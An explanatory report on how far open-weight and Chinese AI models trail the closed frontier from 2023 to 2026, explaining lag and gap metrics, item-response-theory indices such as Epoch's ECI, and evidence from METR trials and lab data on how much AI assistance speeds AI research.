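# Lags between leading and following AI models, 2023 to 2026, and whether they grew as AI began to help build AI

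## How a lag between AI models is measured

Some companies that train large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, keep the trained parameters, or weights, on their own servers and sell access. These models are called closed. Other companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Since 2023 the frontier models, those at or near the highest measured capability at a given date, have all been closed and American, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Other developers trail them by months. A follower model is the best model of a group behind the frontier. People usually track two such groups, open-weight models and Chinese models, which partly overlap. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, but Alibaba sold its Qwen3-Max only as a service, and the American companies Meta and Amazon have published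 weights too.

Over the same years, AI assistance, the use of AI systems to build new ones, went from completing lines of code to writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. If that help speeds up the work, the company with the best model should pull ahead, because it has the best assistant and can usually use it before anyone outside can. If progress also compounds, so that each better model makes the next improvement come faster, the company should pull ahead by more each year. Has the lead of the frontier models over their followers grown?

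Lags between AI models are worth measuring partly because it is so hard to determine directly how much AI speeds up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Measuring a lead is easier, because it only requires comparing models with each other and looking up their release dates. But the result can differ by several months depending on the method, and it is rarely clear from a headline figure which method was used.

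### Lag and gap

A lead between AI models can be measured as a lag or a gap. The lag is the number of months between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and a follower model matching it. The gap is the difference in score between the best frontier model and the best follower model on the same date. On a chart of capability over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two curves and the gap is the vertical distance.

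A lag also depends on the day one measures it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives a clean example, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Its score of 337 put it level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier, so its lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December the figure stood at 93 days. Nobody had touched either model; 29 days had simply gone by without a better open-weight one. That second figure is the running lag, the lag on any given date, and it grows by a day every day until a better follower comes out and it drops. (The gap on 3 December was 31 points, since Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.)

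The running lag rises between follower releases and drops at each one. If each new best follower comes out L months behind, and one appears every N months, the running lag averages L + N/2. For example, a group that is four months behind on each release day and improves its best model every three months is five and a half months behind on average. Both numbers are correct, but comparing a lag at release from one year with an average running lag from a later year would show an increase even if neither measure had changed.

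The speed of the frontier ties the lag to the gap:

gap ≈ lag × speed of the frontier

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On that scale the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best models without such reasoning had been rising by 6 points a year. A follower four months behind would trail by 2 points at the old speed and by 4.7 points at the new one. The gap in points would more than double while the lag in time stayed the same, so a constant lag can hide compounding. The frontier may have sped up again since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, above the earlier trend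 for reasoning models.

### Item response theory

Both quantities need a scale that lasts for years and covers every model. No single benchmark provides one, because the best models soon score close to 100% on any given test, after which it cannot tell them apart, and two models have often taken no test in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, proposes a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale. It lists several uses for the method, including detecting the rapid acceleration that automated AI research might cause.

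The underlying statistical method is item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing. From a record of which students solved which questions, IRT estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty. These estimates depend on each other, so a computer searches for the set of abilities and difficulties that best fits the whole record. The students need not have taken the same exam, as long as the exams overlap.

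The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the simplest version, with AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels, and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). This ratio is the same for every task, so a difference in capability can be interpreted without specifying a task.

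CAISI reports its results on a stretched version of this scale, modeled on chess Elo ratings, on which 200 points multiply the odds of solving a task by three. Under the usual Elo convention, the exact factor is the square root of ten, about 3.2, so 400 points multiply the odds by ten. The effect in percentages depends on the weaker model's success rate. If a model solves a task 10% of the time, its odds are 1 to 9. A model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 9 and solves the task 53% of the time. If the weaker model succeeds half the time, the stronger one succeeds 91% of the time.

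In May 2026 CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1260 and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, roughly a fourteenfold difference in odds. CAISI converts scores to months by fitting straight trend lines through the frontier models, and it estimated the lag at about eight months. The fitting gives equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), so the measured lag of a follower that is strong in mathematics and weak in cybersecurity depends on which domains are included.

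### How Epoch builds its index

Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the same curve with one addition. The institute works with a model's overall score on a benchmark, where CAISI works with single tasks, and it allows each benchmark its own slope:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning coding, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML. A steep benchmark therefore separates models near its difficulty more clearly than a shallow one does, but over a narrower range of capability.

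The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and links them through models that have taken more than one. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B place A and C on a common scale. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since a score near either end gives little information about the model's strength. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not the model's release date, maker or computing budget.

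Each score comes with a range. Until 4 November 2026, the institute estimated that range by bootstrapping. It drew benchmark results at random from its collection and refitted the whole index to them, repeated this hundreds of times, and measured how much each model's score varied. It then switched to a Bayesian method, which starts with deliberately vague assumptions about every capability and difficulty and uses the data to narrow them to a range of plausible values. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, argue that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows two models to be compared directly. The published ECI is now the mean of that range, and the interval around it covers 90% of the probability.

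As a last step, Epoch AI shifts and stretches the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The size of a point is therefore arbitrary, though Epoch AI describes the scale as linear. Points can be roughly compared with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so 8 points would mean tasks about three times as long.

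The 2026 essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as the step from 85 to 100, because modelling assumptions set the size of the steps. The treatment of perfect scores is a small current example of such an assumption. The logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so the Bayesian version of the ECI enters a perfect score as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice.

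The objection is serious for gaps in score but much less so for lags in time. Showing that a follower has just passed a level the frontier passed five months ago requires only the correct order of the models. Every scale that preserves that order gives the same date, so nobody has to decide how much smarter a model scoring 153 is than one scoring 150.

### Kimi K2.6, measured several ways

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and the model scores 151.60 in the table Epoch AI published that May. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.45, so the lag at release was five months.

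That calculation favors the follower. It assumes that the frontier did not advance between GPT-5, which scored 150.00 on 7 August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, released 103 days later. It also treats Kimi K2.6 as nearly matching Gemini 3 Pro, which it trails by almost two points. A straight line between the two closed models reaches Kimi K2.6's score of 151.60 on about 24 September, which makes the lag nearly seven months.

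Unlike the lag, the gap can jump within days. On release day, the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.73, so the gap was 6.1 points. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.35, and the gap rose to 7.8 points, while the lag grew by only three days. At 14 points a year, the formula gives a gap of 5.9 points for a five-month lag and 8.0 points for a 6.8-month lag, which is about the range in the table.

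The interval around Kimi K2.6 in that table, 148.4 to 159.3, seems too wide to give a useful estimate of its lag. At 148.4, the first closed model ahead of it would be GPT-5, and the lag would be more than eight months. At 159.3, Kimi K2.6 would have beaten every closed model on sale that day, and there would be no lag until GPT-5.5 Pro narrowly passed it on the Thursday of that week.

Reading one model's interval while holding the others at their central scores, as in the previous paragraph, exaggerates the uncertainty about the lag, because the errors of different models move together. The top of the interval lies 7.7 points above the central score for both Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, 7.9 for Gemini 3 Pro and 7.6 for GPT-5, although these models come from three companies. The index fits everything jointly, so a random draw of benchmark results that stretches the upper end of the scale raises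 all of these scores at once. Such a draw changes the scores a good deal but the ranking of the models much less.

By September Epoch AI was showing intervals relative to its two anchor models, and the one for Kimi K2.6 had shrunk to between 149.4 and 152.6, around a score of 151.0. On those figures the lag lies between five months and a little over eight. The same September scores also show what refitting does to history:

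| Kimi K2.6, released 20 April 2026 | May 2026 scores | September 2026 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lag behind the first closed model with a higher score | 5.0 months | 5.0 months |
| Lag on a straight line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro | 6.8 months | 7.3 months |
| Gap on release day | 6.1 points | 7.6 points |
| Gap three days later | 7.8 points | 10.7 points |

No model changed between May and September. New results had come in, the institute had refitted the index, and a gap of under 8 points had become one of nearly 11. The simple lag did not move. (The interpolated lag is touchier than the table suggests. The September data also include GPT-5 Pro, from October 2025, and a line that starts there gives six months. Reading the date off the trend line through all the frontier reasoning models gives seven and a half.)

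The simple lag can jump when a score changes only slightly. The Chinese model GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94 in the May table, 0.06 points below GPT-5, so its lag at release was eight months. In September its score was revised to 150.85, which put it ahead of GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. The earliest closed model above it was now Gemini 3 Pro, and its lag fell to four and a half months. The lag for a single model is unreliable in this way whenever its score is close to a frontier model's, so an average over many dates is safer.

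### Why the published average is four months

Epoch AI calculated from the May table that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, with an average gap of 8 points. Its October 2025 analysis had found an average lag of three months since January 2023. The four-month average is shorter than any lag in the table above for Kimi K2.6, the strongest open-weight model of the period. It also doesn't fit the formula, because a four-month lag at 14 points a year should produce a gap of 4.7 points, while the published gap is 8.

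The institute measures a running lag. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the frontier model at the time was not significantly better. It then averages the time between the two dates over all the days. This average should be longer than a lag measured at release, because it includes days when the best open-weight model was months old. Kimi K2.6's lag, for example, grew from 5.0 months on its release day to 6.3 months by 28 May.

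The words "not significantly better" in Epoch's rule shorten the measured lag. A follower counts as having caught up with an older frontier model if it beats that model in at least 5% of the bootstrap draws, so a follower that is probably weaker can still qualify. Epoch compares the two models within the same draw, so the shared errors described above do not favor either one. If the rule instead required the follower's central score to be higher, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

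The gap is the difference between two central scores on each day, and it involves no rule for when a follower has caught up. A lenient rule therefore shortens the lag without changing the gap, which explains most of the mismatch. Six months at 14 points a year comes to 7 points, the bottom of the institute's 90% interval of 7 to 11 for the average gap.

The 5% rule is a reasonable way to handle noisy scores, but it makes lags look shorter when models have few benchmark results. The noisier a follower's score, the more easily it meets the one-in-twenty threshold, so a lightly tested model will look closer to the frontier than a thoroughly tested model with the same central score. This biases comparisons between periods with different amounts of testing.

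The institute names two further biases that run the same way. Leading companies do not always release their best models, so a capability can exist before its public release date. Raschka makes the same reservation about his own figures. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. A held-out benchmark removes that advantage because nobody outside can train on its questions. CAISI included two held-out benchmarks in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and measured a lag of eight months, whereas DeepSeek's own choice of tests had implied two.

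## 2023 to January 2025: from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and for more than a year no open-weight or Chinese model matched it. By January 2025 these models had closed most of the gap. That month DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model with a higher ECI score than any closed model released before mid-December 2024.

AI assistance can explain very little of this. METR estimates that GPT-4's time horizon, the length of task it could finish half the time, was about five minutes. In the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, the time horizon was 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1 that December. These models could help a programmer write a function or fix a bug, but they could not run a research project, and most of the followers could use them too. These two years are therefore a useful baseline for how much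 a lag can change for other reasons.

### Catching up with GPT-4

In 2023 the open-weight models were still behind GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, scores 113.6 on the ECI against GPT-4's 125.8, so SemiAnalysis, a newsletter about the chip and AI industries, seems generous in calling it the first open model that approached the frontier. It got 25% right, no better than guessing, when Epoch AI tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four possible answers each. Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral released in December 2023, reached 118.2 on the ECI, just under GPT-3.5's 118.6.

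In November 2024 Ben Cottier and his colleagues at Epoch AI published a study of how far open models trailed closed ones. According to TIME, they collected hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and compared the best open and closed ones on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They also compared the computing power used in training, because it had usually been a good proxy for capability. Cottier put the lag at about one year.

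The study's estimate of the lag depended heavily on the test, ranging from roughly 5 to 22 months according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). Epoch AI was still quoting that range in 2025. The range spans about 17 months for the same models compared by the same people, so a change of two or three months in any single series looks small.

The study's best-known number is the lag of about 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024. Cottier's team counted the Llama model as matching the first version of GPT-4. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, against an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (though that estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction).

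The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 had reached GPT-4's level slightly earlier. It came out on 7 May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4, and DeepSeek trained it with about 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations, a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. Methods had improved in the meantime, so a company aiming at a known level could reach it with much less computation than the first company had used.

Those 14 months are also the longest lag in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models, which covers January 2023 to December 2025. The running lag averaged seven months and never fell below four.

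The 14-month lag depends on treating scores within one point of each other as equal, since DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.5 and GPT-4 scored 125.8. Without that tolerance, the first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 would be Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 129.3 in September 2024, and the lag would be 18 months.

Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis found an average lag of only 3.5 months for open-weight models over nearly the same years. The difference comes partly from a more lenient rule for catching up, and partly from the inclusion of Meta's and Mistral's models, which are open-weight but not Chinese. For most of the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was about two points ahead of the best Chinese model.

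### Llama 3.1 405B: 16 months behind or 71 days

Llama 3.1 405B's lag is much shorter than 16 months on the ECI, a newer index. It scores 127.7, and the first closed model with a higher score is GPT-4o, at 128.3. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, 71 days before Llama.

The same calculation for five followers of the period, using the scores that Epoch AI published at the end of 2025, gives this:

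| Follower | Released | ECI score | First closed model on sale with a higher score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 113.6 | GPT-3.5 | 16 months |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 118.2 | GPT-3.5 | 21 months |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 125.5 | GPT-4 | 14 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 127.7 | GPT-4o | 2.3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.3 | o1 | 1.1 months |

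The lag fell from 14 months to 2.3 in the eleven weeks between DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 405B. Followers did not suddenly become six times faster. The explanation is the shape of the frontier, and it follows from the relation between lag and gap, turned round:

lag ≈ gap ÷ speed of the frontier

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the best closed score rose 2.5 points in 14 months, or about 2 points a year. At that rate, a one-point gap between two followers means a difference of more than five months in their lags. Llama 3.1 405B scored 2.2 points higher than DeepSeek-V2, which equaled more than a year of frontier progress. At 15 points a year, the same gap would equal less than two months.

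The 16-month and 71-day lags measure different things. The 16 months are the time between the releases of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's answer to it. Llama was well ahead of the original GPT-4 by then. It scored 51% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 49% for GPT-4o. The 71 days are how long a model of Llama's level had already been on sale when Llama was released. Raschka's later series also measures lags at release. Comparing Cottier's 16 months with a recent release-day lag would show a large fall, most of it caused by the change in measure.

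On a third reading, the lag was zero. In its October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The two models' scores differ by 2.3 points, which is less than the uncertainty. The early part of the index is very noisy. The interval for Llama 3.1 405B runs from 114.7 to 131.0, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scores four points below the March version.

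Meta's Llama 3.1 405B looks less impressive on harder practical work. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses the machine-learning coding test WeirdML, finds that Llama took more than a year to replicate GPT-4's capability, and that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already made significant advances over GPT-4 by then. On these tasks Llama had only just reached GPT-4's level, so 16 months is the fairer description of its lag.

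### The frontier speeds up in 2024

The flat stretch ended in 2024. Epoch AI took the best ECI score on each date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Of the 5,000 breakpoints it tried, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% from October 2024.

The evidence for a break is decent, but it rests on few models. Only 17 of the 149 models studied set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. Two lines will always fit better than one, so Epoch AI compared them using two standard criteria that penalise the extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines still scored better about 90% of the time on the more lenient criterion and 80% on the stricter one. The speed-up could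 be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, a way of training by trial and reward. But the 90% interval for the breakpoint runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024. Taken literally, that puts the acceleration before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024.

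The literal reading is probably wrong, because the method puts the bend where the two lines cross, which need not be where a new technique arrived. A jump that follows a flat year pulls the crossing point back into the flat year. For example, starting from o1-preview's score of 135.2 and going backwards at 15.5 points a year, one reaches the level of the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo in early March 2024, half a year before anybody could use a reasoning model. The scores themselves point to reasoning. The frontier gained 2.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and nearly 6 in the three months from o1-mini to o1. (Ordinary models improved in mid-2024 as well, Claude 3.5 Sonnet among them, so reasoning need not be the whole story.)

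Coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run programs by themselves over many steps, are unlikely to have caused the break, since they came into wide use only in 2025. But Epoch AI did not compare its two lines with a smooth exponential curve. If progress had been speeding up gradually, there would be no break to explain, and compounding would also produce a gradual speeding-up. Seventeen data points may be too few to distinguish a break from a smooth curve.

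The followers did not fall further behind when the leaders sped up. Their shortest lag in the table above comes at the end of the period, after the speedup. A leader that speeds up pulls away only if the others cannot soon adopt whatever made it faster, and in this case they could.

### How DeepSeek followed o1

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Reinforcement learning on reasoning comes next and needs problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

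The size of the push depends on how an attempt compares with the others at the same problem:

push on an attempt ∝ its reward − average reward of the group

If the model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds 4 times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. Each success gets a push of +0.75 and each failure a push of −0.25. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, also divides by the spread of rewards across the 16 attempts. Over many rounds, and without anyone writing out example solutions, the model picks up habits that lead to correct answers, such as splitting a problem into steps, checking a result, or abandoning an approach that fails.

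If the model fails all 16 times, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore works only on a model that already sometimes succeeds, so a follower needs a strong pretrained model before it can copy the technique.

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that results improved with both more of this training and more time to think. The most useful fact it revealed was that this approach worked. OpenAI published a few complete chains of reasoning as examples, but it did not publish the algorithm or the training data, and it hid the full reasoning from users of the product.

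DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a strong model without long reasoning that it had released in late December 2024. Ege Erdil estimates that V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and the later training that produced R1 took about 0.6 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI uses these estimates in its data. They imply that turning V3 into a reasoning model took about 15% of the total computation used to train R1.

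That is probably the main reason the lag could fall so fast. V3 itself was well behind. SemiAnalysis puts it level with GPT-4o, which was seven months old by then. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page that tracks the Artificial Analysis index, puts it level with Claude 3 Opus and 9.8 months behind, the widest lag in the page's series. METR's time horizon for V3 matches that of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a lag of six months. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, less than four weeks after V3, and its lag was between one month and a little over four.

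R1's lag is usually given as 130 days, counted from the release of o1-preview in September. This also fits the four-month minimum in the comparison of American and Chinese models. But R1's ECI score of 139.3 is higher than the scores of o1-preview and o1-mini, both released in September, and three points below that of the full o1, which OpenAI released on 17 December. Counting from o1, the first closed model to score higher than R1, gives a lag of 34 days. A straight line from o1-mini's score to o1's, like the one drawn for Kimi K2.6, reaches R1's score at the end of October, for a lag of about 80 days. R1's time horizon of 27 minutes is also between o1-preview's 22 minutes and o1's 39.

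DeepSeek then made it very easy for other followers to erase its lead over them by publishing the weights for unrestricted use, along with a paper that explained the training. The paper described an experiment, R1-Zero, in which DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained V3, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's chains of reasoning grew longer during training, and it began to go back and correct itself. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek started with a small set of written examples and alternated between reinforcement learning and ordinary training. DeepSeek also released smaller models that it had distilled from R1 by training them on R1's outputs.

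### What observers concluded at the time

Observers in late 2024 mostly expected the distances between developers to shrink. In October, Fortune (2024) covered the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI report under a headline saying that OpenAI's lead had vanished. The headline referred to rivals such as Anthropic and Google, but o1 had put OpenAI back in front on the ECI a month earlier. Cottier's team described a one-year lag as a window in which governments and laboratories could examine a new capability before it appeared in a model that anyone could download.

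Many people expected Meta to close the remaining gap. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024, "We expect future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry." TIME thought that Llama 4 could narrow the lag further if Meta released it openly. Meta openly released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but the larger, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 132.7 on the ECI, almost seven points below R1.

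R1 persuaded people that the frontier was easy to follow. Eleven days after its release, Erdil wrote that it rivalled o1 at 30 times lower cost, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Six months later, Özcan and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had narrowed the lag and described open-weight and closed models as "advancing in a tight loop".

R1 was a single exception to a wide gap between leading and downloadable models. Epoch AI pointed out that o1 had beaten Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model of its day, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had also announced o3, a stronger successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 came out. The version it released the following April scored 146.8, more than seven points above R1, so OpenAI's best model in January was probably a good deal further ahead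 of R1 than the best one it was selling.

Later measurements suggest that the gap was at a low point in January 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. In the comparison of American and Chinese models, no Chinese model had passed o3's score by December 2025, eight months after OpenAI released it.

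## How much AI has sped up its own development, 2023 to 2026

By 2026 AI wrote most of the new code at the leading laboratories, but that share is only loosely related to how fast models improve. It is not even enough to determine how much faster one engineer works. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. A few months later METR timed experienced programmers and found that they worked more slowly with AI than without it.

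### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours out of every 100 on coding, and AI makes coding five times faster. The coding now takes 8 hours and the other work still takes 60, so the researcher finishes the same work in 68 hours. In general, if coding takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster,

speed-up of research work = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding takes 40 of every 100 hours of work and becomes 5 times as fast, the work as a whole becomes 1.47 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the overall speed-up would reach only 1.67 times, because the other 60 hours would remain.

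Faster research work speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance does not supply it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, software progress speeds up by the square root of the labour speed-up, so a labour speed-up of 1.47 makes software progress 1.21 times as fast. Models also improve because companies train them with more computation each year. If software and computation each accounted for half of past progress, the overall speed-up is the average of 1.21 and 1, so coding that is five times faster would make AI progress about 11% faster.

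By the same reasoning, doubling overall progress while computation grows at its old rate would require software progress to become three times as fast, and research labour nine times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR, gets a similar range of four to nine times for research labour, but settles on about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls the figure very uncertain.

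The 1.47 figure assumes that researchers do the same mix of work as before, but the mix has changed. If each research result still needed the same amount of code, a laboratory's code output would rise only as fast as its research, by at most 1.67 times in this example. Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in merged lines of code by the second quarter of 2026, so its engineers must be writing far more code per result. The extra code may be tests, tools and prototypes that nobody would have bothered with before, or just longer programs. Some of it replaces other work. A formula that allows for this substitution converts an eightfold rise in code, with a 40% share for coding, into a research speed-up of 8^0.4, or about 2.3. The eightfold rise is therefore compatible with a research speed-up anywhere from well under 1.67 to about 2.3, before accounting for computing power.

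### Two randomised trials

METR ran its first trial from February to June 2025 with experienced developers who maintain open-source software. Each developer listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers had expected it to make them faster.

The result surprised many people. It shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, which matters because much of the later evidence is self-reported. It is weak evidence about the effect on the best engineers at an AI laboratory in 2026.

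METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The trial included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The returning developers finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took only 4% less time, and that interval also included zero.

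Both figures are probably too low. By late 2025 many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users never joined. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take AI 2 hours and him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Developers running several agents at once could not easily say how long a task had taken them. METR considers the results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up and is redesigning the study.

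An engineer who saves 18% of their time works about 1.22 times as fast. By the calculation above, with coding still at 40%, that speeds up AI progress by about 2%. This effect is too small to change any of the lags in the previous section, even if the true saving was a few times larger.

### Code and agents inside the laboratories

The public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives a better view of a team that uses AI heavily. In July 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of 7,524 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that the Codex team had merged. Three AI models estimated how long each pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked.

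| Quarter | Working days counted | Days with 12 or more hours of unassisted work | Days with 24 or more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The last column is striking because nobody can do 24 hours of work by hand in a day. Epoch AI's headline compares 2% in the first quarter of 2025 with 8% a year later. But the 2% comes from only two days out of 101, and the share stayed at about 1% for the rest of 2025. It then rose to 5% in a single quarter early in 2026.

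The estimates seem more reliable for timing than for size. The three AI judges agreed closely on which changes were bigger, but on a typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. Codex is a product, so getting a lot done on it in a day doesn't necessarily bring a better model closer.

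Use of agents inside OpenAI grew much faster than the company's output. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI text and code in June 2026 as in November 2025. That is a doubling every five or six weeks. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a similar pace when the researchers' use is valued at OpenAI's customer prices. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 workdays by agents for every workday by a human researcher, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*.

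These figures measure how much AI the researchers use, and nobody thinks research itself sped up fiftyfold. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures because AI research has many possible bottlenecks and people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

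Anthropic has relied more on asking its staff. They estimated a productivity gain of about four times with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026. According to the model's documentation, 4 of 18 staff thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. Cotra reports that by November, informal estimates had reached about twelve times with internal models, which she finds surprisingly close to her figure of ten.

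The match is weaker support than it looks, partly because the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed. METR (2026) also reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and gave it little weight, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had framed the questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion the survey supported, that the model of the time could not automate research, but on the basis of other evidence. Neither number seems reliable, but the rise from four to twelve within a year probably reflects a real change.

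### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The best evidence on progress as a whole comes from a single company. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half people, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

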